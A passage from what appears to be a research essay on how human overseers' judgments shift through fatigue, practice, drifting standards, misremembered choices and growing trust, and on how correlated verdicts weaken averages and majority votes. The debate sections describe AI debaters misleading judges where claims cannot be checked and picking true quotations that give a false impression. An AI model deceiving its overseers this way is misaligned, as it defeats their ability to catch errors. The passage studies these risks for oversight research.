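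Some of the eighteen may have declined only by chance. A worker whose true accuracy stays at 85 percent would still show a drop this large in about one session in fifty. It would help to count the workers who improved by more than 10 points, since chance produces gains as well as drops. But chance can't explain the most extreme records. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got most of the rest of the session wrong. Another fell to about 15 percent accuracy for some twenty images and then recovered completely. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so the images weren't the cause. These workers look more like people who stopped paying attention than people who slowly tired. However, a count of large drops can't rule out a decline of one or two points shared by all workers.

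Over longer periods, average quality barely changes. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied three image-labeling tasks that ran for three to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 batches, average accuracy went from 97.9 to 96.6 percent for describing images, from 88.4 to 87.5 percent for writing questions and answers about them, and from 88.1 to 89.0 percent for checking other workers' answers. Checking also became about 25 percent faster.

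Measuring accuracy alone would have missed some satisficing, because a few workers began by describing each picture and ended up submitting generic sentences that were true of almost any picture. Hata and colleagues measured how often workers repeated the same word pairs, and classed about 7 percent of the long-term workers as satisficers in the description task and 2 percent in the question task. An overseer could satisfice in the same way by writing the same safe comment on every report.

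Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers do only as much as they must. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a task that required either 70 or 96 percent accuracy on hidden test items, and showed some workers their running score. If workers were saving effort, those with the 70 percent target should have done worse, especially when they could see how far their score exceeded it. Average accuracy was between 93 and 95 percent in all four groups. Many workers who fell short of the 96 percent target left instead of trying harder. Of the 267 who completed work under that target and could see their score, 200 stopped once it dropped below 96 percent.

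The long-term figures are limited evidence about fatigue, because workers could take a break or quit whenever they felt tired, and the researchers measured change over each worker's whole time on the task, not within a sitting. An expert who has to clear a queue of AI outputs by the end of the day can't protect her accuracy by stopping when she gets tired.

### The parole judges

The most famous evidence of fatigue in expert judgment comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) collected 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favor about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65 percent.

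Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down until they fall back on the default, which is to leave the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusing did seem to take less work. Unfavorable rulings took an average of 5.2 minutes and favorable ones 7.4, and written verdicts were about half as long when the judge refused.

This interpretation holds only if the strength of a case is unrelated to its place in the session. In 2011, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this after interviewing people involved in the hearings. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they accounted for legal representation. But Glöckner wrote in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016) that they had not reported whether it remained as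 steep.

Glöckner also found that favorable rulings could become rarer before a break even if the cases came in random order and the judge never tired or made a mistake. Suppose a judge has five minutes left before lunch and doesn't want to start a case that will take longer. In one version of his simulation, 46 percent of the cases that end in refusal would fit into five minutes, but only 12 percent of those that end favorably would. If 36 percent of all cases deserve a favorable ruling, as in the original data, only about 13 percent of the cases that fit deserve one. The longer cases move to the start of the next session and raise the share of favorable rulings there. The simulated drop is similar in shape and size to the real one.

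The simulation shows only that scheduling could have caused the pattern. The 12 and 46 percent figures imply that rulings typically vary in length by about two minutes around the average. Danziger and colleagues recorded a spread of about five minutes, which would weaken the selection, although Glöckner got a similar curve from a version with a more realistic distribution of times. The simulated judge must also be able to guess how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned the details only when the prisoner appeared. Without that foresight, the effect disappears. A downward slope returns only if the simulation both drops the last 5 percent of cases, as the original graph did, and makes successive rulings slightly alike.

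The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A fall from 65 to 5 percent is equivalent to almost two standard deviations. Glöckner compares this with an experiment on mental depletion, run by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, that found an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. Judges may still become somewhat harsher as a session goes on, but these rulings are poor evidence of how much.

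### Nurses on overlapping shifts

Andersson and colleagues designed a test that avoids most of these problems. They studied nurses on 1177, a Swedish medical advice phone line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-level scale. The journal accepted the analysis plan before the researchers could see the data, which matters because almost any trend can be interpreted as fatigue once the results are known. Earlier studies, for example, had counted both more antibiotic prescriptions and fewer recommendations for surgery as signs of fatigue.

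In the early afternoon, the morning and afternoon shifts overlap, and calls from the same pool of patients reach nurses in an essentially random order. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. The researchers predicted that the tired nurses would give more urgent, and therefore more cautious, ratings and would more often give the rating they each used most for that type of call.

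Neither prediction held. Across 9,648 calls, the tired nurses' ratings were 0.07 points higher on the five-level scale, or 0.05 standard deviations (95 percent interval −0.002 to 0.102). Their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7 percent higher, a difference of less than two percentage points in probability, and again the interval included zero. In a second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, both differences were slightly in the opposite direction from the predictions. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as under the researchers' model of a fatigue effect.

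Nurses at the same service gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around eight in the morning and 19.3 percent at around six in the evening. Using time of day as the measure of fatigue would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion. Andersson and colleagues put little weight on this trend because different patients call at different hours.

Their result is strong evidence against a large shift towards the default, but they couldn't test accuracy because they had no correct answer for each call. The nurses also averaged almost five minutes between calls, including time spent on notes, so judges without such pauses might tire more.

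### Radiologists

For medical images, researchers can often find out later whether the expert was right. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists read test sets of mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called normal, was 82.74 percent between eight and ten in the morning and 71.70 percent between ten and noon. It returned to 81.39 percent in the middle of the afternoon, then fell to 73.95 percent later on. Their ability to find cancers did not clearly change.

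The evidence for an 11-point drop within a morning is weak. Specificity was the only one of three measures that varied significantly with the time of day, and its p-value of 0.027 would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing three measures. The analysis also compared times of day rather than the beginning and end of each radiologist's session. A third of the test cases showed cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred women in ordinary screening.

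Hospital studies suggest that very long shifts increase serious errors. The review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. Senior staff found major discrepancies in 2 percent of the trainees' reports from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1 percent of earlier reports. A second study, covering 2.9 million examinations, found more major discrepancies on longer shifts, on busier shifts and towards the end of a shift. Neither study randomly assigned cases to the start or end of a shift, so harder cases late in a shift could explain part of the difference.

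Experience may offer some protection. According to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2022), less experienced radiologists reading three-dimensional mammograms recalled more women for extra tests later in the day, but there was no evidence of this among those with more than five years' experience. Other effects are real but too small to matter much. Becker, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting*, found that average suspicion scores on a five-point scale rose by 0.005 points an hour across 35,004 reports, or 0.05 points over a ten-hour day.

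Laboratory experiments have found larger changes within a single session than studies of ordinary practice have. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed six experiments on reading medical images and found that readers got 9 to 23 percent faster as they went on. In the sessions of 60 to 100 cases, readers also became more inclined to call an image normal. Sensitivity fell most, by 41 percentage points, in a set of 100 chest scans. But in sessions of 27 mammograms, readers got better at recognizing both cancers and healthy cases, as one would expect from practice. Most of these experiments used only a few case orders, so differences between the early and late cases may have distorted the estimates.

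The best evidence from ordinary work comes from the English breast screening program. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women and chose their own pace and breaks. Over 200 consecutive cases, the experts' average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 percent, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their cancer detection rate did not change significantly.

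Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think recalls fall because experts come to search each image more briefly and demand stronger evidence before recalling someone, while their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stays the same. Differences between cases don't explain the fall, because in half of the underlying trial two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. A lasting gain in skill doesn't explain it either, because the recall rate rose again after a 20-minute break and rose further after a night's rest.

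The null result for missed cancers does not rule out a decline. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2 percent for every five extra cases, which compounds to about 8 percent over 200 cases, with a range from a 21 percent fall to a 3 percent rise. In Norway, Backmann and colleagues estimated that correct detections fell by about 10 percent between positions 10 and 200, from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings. The two programs may therefore have seen the same small decline, which was statistically significant only in Norway. A separate question for spot-checking is whether people miss more rare targets the longer they watch.

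### Which claims about fatigue survive

The evidence does not support the claim that judges fall back on their default after a dozen or so decisions. That claim rests mainly on the parole rulings, and the nurses showed no similar pattern after 26 calls. People do speed up, but speed alone is weak evidence about quality. Crowdworkers and screening experts both became about a quarter faster without a clear loss of accuracy.

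There is good evidence that effort declines in long questionnaires, where nothing depends on the answers, and among a small minority of crowdworkers. Attention checks caught only half of the sharp declines in CIFAR-10H, so a developer who relies on them will miss some workers who stop trying partway through. People plausibly also lose capacity on shifts of ten hours or more, but nobody has cleanly separated this loss from changes in the cases they handle.

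The change in the English experts' recall rate is the most important finding for the stateless model. Their ability to recognize cancer seems to have stayed about the same, but they were more likely to recall a patient over a borderline mammogram at the start of a session than two hundred cases later. An overseer's judgments can therefore shift even when her accuracy holds steady. A developer who tests her only on clear-cut cases could find no decline, even though her verdicts on borderline cases depend on when she sees them.

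## Learning across queries: practice, shifting standards and trust

The English screening experts went back to recalling more women after a break, and recalled still more after a night's sleep. What a judge learns lasts longer. After a month of judging debates, she may be better at the task, apply a different standard, know more about the subject and have a view on which AI systems to believe. All of this is part of her state, but developers want some of it, because a judge who forgot everything overnight would make the same beginner's mistakes every day.

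### Getting better at the task

People who label short texts need time to get used to the work. Räbiger and colleagues found an early phase of about 25 tweets before annotation times settled down. That phase would cover half of a newcomer's first batch in the study by Beck and colleagues, which used batches of 50 tweets. Such practice mostly improves later verdicts, but it also makes a label's quality depend on how many labels the annotator has already given.

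The order of the items matters more when one kind is rare. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (Pandey, Purohit and colleagues, 2022) considers volunteers who sort social media posts into categories during a disaster, such as infrastructure damage, donations, and caution and advice. It distinguishes mistakes, which people make because they haven't yet learned what belongs in a category, from slips, which people make despite knowing the category well.

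Suppose only one post in thirty is about donations. A volunteer who has read damage reports for an hour may miscategorize the first donation post because she has hardly seen any, which is a mistake. If she learned the category yesterday but has just read two hundred damage reports, she may miscategorize it because "damage" is the label that comes to mind, which is a slip. Bunching the rare posts together can cause the opposite slip. After ten donation posts in quick succession, she may apply the donation label to a post that only mentions money.

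Mistakes and slips can produce the same wrong label, but they need different remedies. Showing people more examples helps with mistakes. It is unlikely to prevent slips, so Pandey and colleagues recommend keeping the mix of items in any stretch of work close to the overall mix. They tested their account in laboratory and crowdsourcing experiments, and report that scheduling items with human error in mind produced more accurate classifiers. An overseer's record may help distinguish slips from mistakes. If she correctly flagged a certain flaw last week and missed it today, she is more likely to have slipped than to have never learned it.

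What people learn about a task can also go out of date. Early in a hurricane, posts offering caution and advice tend to be urgent, general warnings. Later they may tell people not to drink contaminated water, and a volunteer who learned to identify such posts from the early ones may miss these. Overseers of AI systems have the same problem, and training can make it worse. If an overseer has learned to spot careless reports by their invented citations, training on her verdicts may produce a system that cites real papers but is just as careless about everything else.

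### Settling on a standard

Signal detection theory, a model that psychologists use for yes/no judgments, separates a judge's skill from her standards. Suppose each item gives the judge an impression of how bad it is, and she objects whenever that impression exceeds a cutoff, which is her standard. Her skill, written d′, is the distance between her average impressions of bad and good items, measured in standard deviations.

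A judge with a d′ of 2 and a cutoff halfway between the averages for good and bad items catches 84 percent of bad items and wrongly objects to 16 percent of good ones. If practice raises her d′ to 2.5 and the cutoff stays halfway, she catches 89 percent and wrongly objects to 11 percent. If her d′ stays at 2 but she raises her cutoff by half a standard deviation, she catches 69 percent and wrongly objects to 7 percent. Whether the higher cutoff is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Either change gives her later verdicts different error rates from her earlier ones.

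People often can't set their standard in advance, because they don't know what can go wrong until they see it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this problem criteria drift. They built a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs and compares those checks with the developer's own grades. The nine practitioners who tried it had to grade some outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. Some added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, or reinterpreted existing ones. Some criteria also seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen. A qualitative study of nine people can't show how common this is or how much it changes the grades.

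Criteria drift often improves later verdicts, because a grader learns about failures she hadn't imagined at the start, but it can leave her earlier grades inconsistent with her new standard. Suppose she grades a hundred outputs and, after the first forty, decides to reject any answer that doesn't state how certain it is. The first forty grades now include approvals she would no longer give. If a developer treats all hundred grades as draws from one function H(x), a model trained on them will learn a mixture of the two standards.

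Drift can also make the standard worse. If judges adapt their criteria to the outputs they see, whatever produces those outputs has some influence over the criteria. An overseer who has read fifty reports with vague descriptions of their methods may come to accept vagueness as normal. The effect of contrast with the previous item would fade after a few more items, but a lowered standard could last until something prompts her to reconsider it.

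### Remembering one's own verdicts

A judge who wants to keep her standard steady could look back at how she decided similar cases, as courts do with precedents. That only works if she knows what she decided, and people can be bad at this. In a choice-blindness experiment, a participant picks one of two options, and the experimenter secretly swaps them and asks her to explain a choice she didn't make. In the original version, which used photographs of faces, participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time.

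In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when their choices are swapped in the kind of comparison that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI responses, chose the better one in each pair and explained their choice on the next page. On a fifth of the trials, four per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants missed 91 percent of the 200 swaps (95 percent interval 86 to 94), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

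One participant saw two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one about the planet Venus. The next page showed the explanation the participant had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91 percent figure probably overstates how much people had forgotten. Participants could notice a swap only by remembering the text, because the page didn't show the two responses side by side or label them A and B. But some may have noticed and kept quiet. Nine of the 39 who had missed every swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, and some participants who reported nothing still gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen. Many of the choices must also have been close, since participants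 agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time. People seem to remember firmer views better. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

Forgetting could make repeated judgments more independent. The essay marker who recognizes an essay can repeat her verdict only if she remembers it. If annotators lose track of a choice within a page, their second opinion on an unfamiliar text may be more independent of the first than one would expect. Wu didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so the experiment can't show whether this happens.

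A false memory can also become part of the judge's state. Wu cites experiments in which researchers swapped people's choices between faces, and the swaps influenced their later choices. In other experiments, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, which shifted how they intended to vote. If an AI assistant keeps the notes, it might tell an overseer that she accepted a certain kind of shortcut last week when she had rejected it. She may not notice the error, and may then accept the shortcut to be consistent.

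### Picking up facts

Learning about the subject can make a judge better or worse at deciding later debates. A judge who finds out in Monday's debate that a drug trial had no control group will be better prepared for Tuesday's debate about the same drug. But if the dishonest debater wins on Monday, the judge takes a false belief into Tuesday's debate, which can lead to several more wrong verdicts.

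*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring this kind of carry-over. Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered scientific and technological developments that most of the public doesn't know about. Each person took part in only one session, to prevent one debate from contaminating the next. In the basic version, a participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (p = 0.028).

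In another version, the final question was about a different point within the same topic. For example, a participant might read a debate about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research, and then decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The debaters had to stick to one overall story about the topic, so a participant who believed after the debate that supersonic airliners had existed could work out the second answer. Accuracy rose from 50.6 percent before the debate to 58.4 percent after it, but the change was not significant.

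Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because people ended up about equally accurate in both versions. This is weak evidence, since the interval for final accuracy on the related questions runs from 49 to 67 percent, which includes chance accuracy. The figures before and after the debate also come from different questions, and the later ones may have been easier. The difference in final accuracy between the two versions could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. But the data don't rule out carry-over, and a real effect of 8 points would matter a great deal to an overseer who judges many debates on one subject.

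Even a single session involves more than one query. Participants chose a statement before the debate, and committing to that answer may have influenced their second choice. Limiting people to one debate removes what they might have learned from earlier debates, but it doesn't remove the influence of their first choice.

### Learning whom to trust

A judge can also learn about the source of a claim. Suppose she starts out thinking that an AI debater's rate of true claims is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. She then checks 20 of its claims and finds that all are true. Under Laplace's rule of succession, she should now give its next claim a 21/22 chance of being true, or about 95 percent, before looking at any other evidence.

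She can't fully check the next claim, and the evidence she can see counts against it by three to one. Before the 20 checks, she would have given it a 25 percent chance of being true and rejected it. Now the odds in its favor are 21 to 3, an 87.5 percent chance, so she accepts the same claim on the same evidence because her trust has grown.

The judge's reasoning is sound if the claims she can't check are as reliable as the ones she can. But a debater that earns reward by winning has an incentive to be accurate where she can check and to mislead her where she can't. The claims that passed her checks would then make her more likely to accept the false ones.

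Trust can have a large effect when there is no opposing debater. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged statements about COVID-19 after either a debate or a consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. When the adviser disagreed with the judge's first answer, the judge switched 75 percent of the time if the adviser was right, and gave up a correct answer 51 percent of the time if the adviser was wrong. So judges could tell good advice from bad only to some extent. Rahman and colleagues don't report whether people became more or less willing to follow the adviser over successive sessions.

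*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gives the best description of judges learning about an AI source. Nineteen people, most of them members of a university debating team, took turns as debaters and judges on questions about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Judges learned the right answer after every session, and the group met regularly to discuss the sessions that had gone wrong.

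In those meetings they collected ways to catch GPT-4 when it was arguing for a wrong answer. They could ask it to summarize the whole story, which might give the right answer away, or ask it about the opposing answer. They also learned to suspect arguments with few quotations. Judges were right in 87 percent of the consultancies where the AI defended a wrong answer and 74 percent of those where it defended the right one. There were only 76 AI consultancies, so that gap could easily be due to chance. Still, the judges clearly had less trouble with the AI than with dishonest human consultants, who fooled them 40 percent of the time.

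These habits improved verdicts only because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Michael and colleagues suggest this may be partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. A judge who keeps using the same tests after the developer replaces the model could do worse than a newcomer. If the new model can summarize a story without revealing that it is lying, she may take its smooth answer as a sign of honesty.

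### How debate experiments handle returning judges

Researchers who test debate usually treat learning as contamination. They want to measure how much a debate helps someone who can't answer the question alone, and a judge who already knows the story spoils that measurement. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) could reuse the same questions in every experiment with AI judges, but not with people, "since humans remember past experiments". They also ruled out asking judges a second question about a story they had already seen, which left 200 usable questions. After the initial training, they stopped telling judges how they had done, to reduce learning.

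| Experiment | Judges | Sessions per judge | Main precaution or adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | 1 | Nobody returns |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68, then 51 of the same people | 6.6 consultancies, then 8.8 debates, on average | The statistical models allow for differences between people |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 | About 22 on average | One question per story for each judge |
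| Khan and colleagues | 21 | About 200, if spread evenly | No repeated questions or stories, and no feedback after training |

Avoiding repeated questions limits only what judges learn about particular stories. They can still get better at judging, change their standards or decide which kinds of argument to trust. How much this affects a study's main result depends on the order in which participants did their tasks.

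In the COVID-19 experiment, all the consultancies came first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of the 68 judges to continue, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Final accuracy was 60.0 percent with consultancy and 70.1 percent with debate, but the debate judges had more practice and had been selected. Accuracy before seeing any arguments was similar in the two phases, at 61.4 percent for consultancy and 63.2 percent for debate. Practice could still have taught the judges to ask better questions or weigh the answers more carefully, so some of the 10-point difference may not be due to debate.

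The order worked the other way for Michael and colleagues, who began collecting debates between humans in February 2023 and introduced consultancies only in June. Judges scored 84 percent with human debaters and 74 percent with human consultants. General practice can't easily explain that difference, because it should have helped consultancy, which came later. Practice at debates in particular might explain it, since the judges were already experienced with debates when they were still getting used to consultancies. The group of participants also changed over those months. The difference remained just significant (p = 0.049) after the researchers adjusted for differences in skill between judges, but that adjustment doesn't cover changes in one judge over time.

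In the cleanest comparison, from Khan and colleagues, each judge did roughly equal numbers of debates and consultancies within the same four weeks, so practice should have helped both about equally. Judges were correct in 88 percent of debates and 78 percent of consultancies. Learning probably explains little of that difference, but it may have raised the 88 percent itself. The researchers had picked the 21 judges from 30 after a trial period, partly because they agreed with one another, and the judges had already worked through several weeks of earlier experiments, so new judges might do worse.

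None of these groups appears to have published an analysis of how judges' accuracy changed from their first session to their last. The closest evidence comes from successive experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which accuracy on debates without judge interaction stayed between 86 and 92 percent, making a collapse unlikely. But the researchers also changed the questions, prompts and debaters between experiments, generally making the debaters more persuasive, so judges could have improved or deteriorated by several points without anyone noticing.

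### After hundreds of debates

Khan and colleagues recruited 21 judges, who made about 4,300 judgments between November 2023 and January 2024, or roughly 200 each. That is probably close to a real overseer's workload, so researchers could learn a lot from their records about how judges change with practice. But simply comparing early and late sessions of the main test would not be enough. The test contains about 480 debates, and with accuracy near 88 percent, the difference between its two halves has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a five-point drop in judges' accuracy over a month could go undetected.

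A better test would give the same debate transcripts to newcomers and to people who have already judged two hundred others. A difference between the groups then couldn't come from the questions or the debaters. To keep the groups comparable, researchers could recruit everyone at once and randomly decide who starts early and who starts late.

It is also unclear how well judges learn without feedback. The judges on the debating team saw the right answer every time, so they could learn which of their habits worked. An overseer will rarely see the right answer, because developers use debate for questions whose answers they don't know. Without feedback, a judge may grow faster and more confident while repeating the same errors. The judges in the larger study also worked without feedback, but only for a few months, and there is no published record of how their confidence changed.

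The human debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues could learn from their judges, but none of the AI debaters in these experiments trained on human verdicts. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by having another AI model pick the best of several arguments. In real training, the debaters and the judge would adapt to each other. When the researchers surveyed their judges partway through, 81 percent of those who replied said they relied mostly on quotations from the story. This was sensible, because software had checked the quotations. But over hundreds of debates, debaters trained on such verdicts could learn to choose accurate quotations that give a false impression, and nobody has yet measured whether judges would notice in time.

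## What dependence does to averages and majority votes

Developers can usually collect several verdicts and average them or take a majority vote, expecting individual mistakes to cancel out. How well this works depends on what the mistakes have in common. Some kinds of dependence have the same effect as losing a fifth of the judgments, while others mean that judgments after the first few dozen add almost nothing.

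### Independent judgments

Suppose half of all people would object to a certain AI output, and a developer estimates that share by asking n people. If the answers are independent, the typical error of the estimate is 50/√n percentage points. The error is 5 points for 100 answers and 2.5 points for 400, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

Majority votes improve much faster than averages as independent judges are added. A theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 implies that if each judge is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. If each judge independently errs 10 percent of the time, a majority of 101 errs about once in a trillion trillion questions. No real panel is that accurate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls the idea that huge groups are infallible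 untenable, mainly because real voters share evidence and circumstances.

Effective sample size measures the cost of dependence. It is the number of independent judgments that would give the same precision as the correlated ones collected. The variance of an average depends on the correlation between every pair of judgments in it, so if r is the average correlation over all pairs,

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

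The important question is therefore how many pairs are correlated, as well as how strongly.

### Short memory

With short memory, each verdict depends a little on the one before, and the influence soon fades. If neighboring verdicts have a correlation of φ, verdicts two places apart have a correlation of φ², those three places apart φ³, and so on. In a long series, (n − 1)r then comes to about 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …), or 2φ/(1 − φ). Putting this into the formula gives an effective sample size of about

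n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

which Zięba (2010), in *Effective Number of Observations and Unbiased Estimators of Variance for Autocorrelated Data*, gives for repeated physical measurements. At φ = 0.1, 100 judgments are worth about 82 and 10,000 are worth about 8,200. The developer loses a fixed fraction and can make up for it by collecting more.

Mathur and colleagues measured a carry-over of 0.03 among reliable translation raters. At that level, 100 ratings would be worth about 94 independent ones. At the 0.19 measured among careless raters, they would be worth 68.

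Contrast effects and the gambler's fallacy make φ negative, and the effective sample size can then exceed n. For similar asylum cases on the same day, φ was about −0.033, so 100 decisions would estimate a judge's average grant rate as precisely as 107 independent ones. But effective sample size describes only the average, and a judge who alternates too much keeps her total steady by giving some applicants the wrong decision.

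### Shared state

Now suppose that one condition affects all the judgments, such as an ambiguous instruction that every judge reads on the same morning. Every pair then has the same correlation ρ, and the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.05, 100 judgments are worth about 17 independent ones. A thousand are worth slightly less than 20, which is the limit for any number of judgments because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. With short memory at φ = 0.05, 100 judgments would still be worth about 90. Neighboring judgments are equally correlated in both cases, but short memory leaves other pairs almost uncorrelated, and only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are neighbors. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found that such limits "tend to be remarkably low".

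This can happen even when judges don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from affecting the next, but a hot room or a misleading witness can still push several votes in the same direction.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the formula to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of reward modeling for chatbots, in which raters choose between outputs. In its example, 1,000 raters are split into groups of 200, and the raters in each group work under the same conditions. If ρ is 0.1 within a group, the 1,000 raters are equivalent to about 48 independent raters. Split into a hundred groups of ten, they would be equivalent to about 526. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

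### Persistent shift

A shared state can average out if it varies and the developer collects judgments at enough different times, but a persistent shift doesn't average out because it is always in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the case where stressful working conditions make raters favor comforting answers. If 20 percent of choices come from stressed raters, and stress raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall share of comforting choices rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, even if every rater is independent and however many raters there are.

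The table compares typical errors when the true share is 50 percent.

| Kind of dependence | 100 judgments | 1,000 judgments | 10,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 points | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Short memory, φ = 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Shared state, ρ = 0.05 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Persistent shift of 3 points | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The shift hardly matters with 100 judgments, but with 10,000 it causes nearly all the error. The developer will probably not notice, because the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 52 to 54 percent, which looks precise but excludes the true value.

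Training can also enlarge a small shift. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a reward model that fits a 53 percent preference instead of an even split gives the favored answer about 0.12 more reward. At the ideal end point of training, this multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. The size of the effect in real systems has not been measured.

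Whether a state counts as shared or persistent depends partly on how the developer collects the data. Suppose a judge's mood gives any two of her verdicts from the same session a correlation of 0.05, but her mood in one session is unrelated to her mood in the next. Averaging a hundred verdicts from one session is then about as precise as averaging 17 independent verdicts, while averaging ten verdicts from each of ten sessions is about as precise as averaging 69. Spreading the work across sessions won't recover her old standard if it has changed permanently.

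### When a majority doesn't help

Majority votes can hide a shared state or make its effects worse. Suppose each judge errs 10 percent of the time overall, mostly because of a bad state that affects the whole panel at once. The bad state occurs 10 percent of the time and raises each judge's error rate to 60 percent. Otherwise, each judge errs about 4.4 percent of the time. Within either state, the judges err independently.

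In the good state, a majority of 101 judges is almost never wrong. In the bad state, each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Overall, the panel errs 9.8 percent of the time, barely better than a single judge. If the judges were independent and individually just as accurate, the majority would almost never be wrong.

A smaller panel would do better. Three judges would be wrong 7.0 percent of the time and five judges 6.9 percent, because in the bad state a small panel sometimes reaches the right answer by chance, and adding judges makes that less likely. If the bad state occurred 20 percent of the time and judges otherwise erred 2.5 percent of the time, one judge would be wrong in 14 percent of cases and a panel of 101 in almost 20 percent. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) warns that correlated errors can reverse the advantage of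 a majority vote, as they do in this example.

The result depends on whether the bad state makes a judge more likely to be wrong than right. A milder state might occur 18.5 percent of the time and raise the error rate to 45 percent, with judges erring about 2.1 percent of the time otherwise. Individual accuracy and the correlation between two judges' errors (0.31) are the same as in the first example, but the panel of 101 is now wrong only about 3 percent of the time, and a panel of 1,001 would almost never be wrong. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits the general point to Kaniovski, who showed in 2010 that panels with identical pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy. A developer who knows only ρ can therefore calculate the precision of an average, but not the reliability of a majority vote.

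Misleading evidence can have the same effect as a bad state. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) consider a jury misled by an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to the crime scene. They prove that as such a jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way. Earlier models of dependence mostly found that correlation slows the approach to certainty, but in this model the jury never approaches certainty. Everyone who judges a debate reads the same transcript, so a transcript that misleads most readers will mislead most panels too. Replacing the judges with fresh ones wouldn't remove this systematic error.

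### One person a hundred times, or a hundred people once

Asking one expert a hundred times is tempting when experts are scarce. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) compared asking one person repeatedly with asking different people, using three competitions run by a Dutch casino chain. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a giant champagne glass, with €100,000 for the closest guess. The competitions drew about 1.2 million guesses, and many people guessed more than once.

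The researchers split the error in person i's guess number j, measured on a logarithmic scale, into three parts:

error = μ + uᵢ + vᵢⱼ

Here μ is a bias shared by the whole population, uᵢ is the person's lasting bias, and vᵢⱼ is noise that changes from guess to guess. Averaging one person's guesses removes only the noise, while averaging across people also removes the personal biases.

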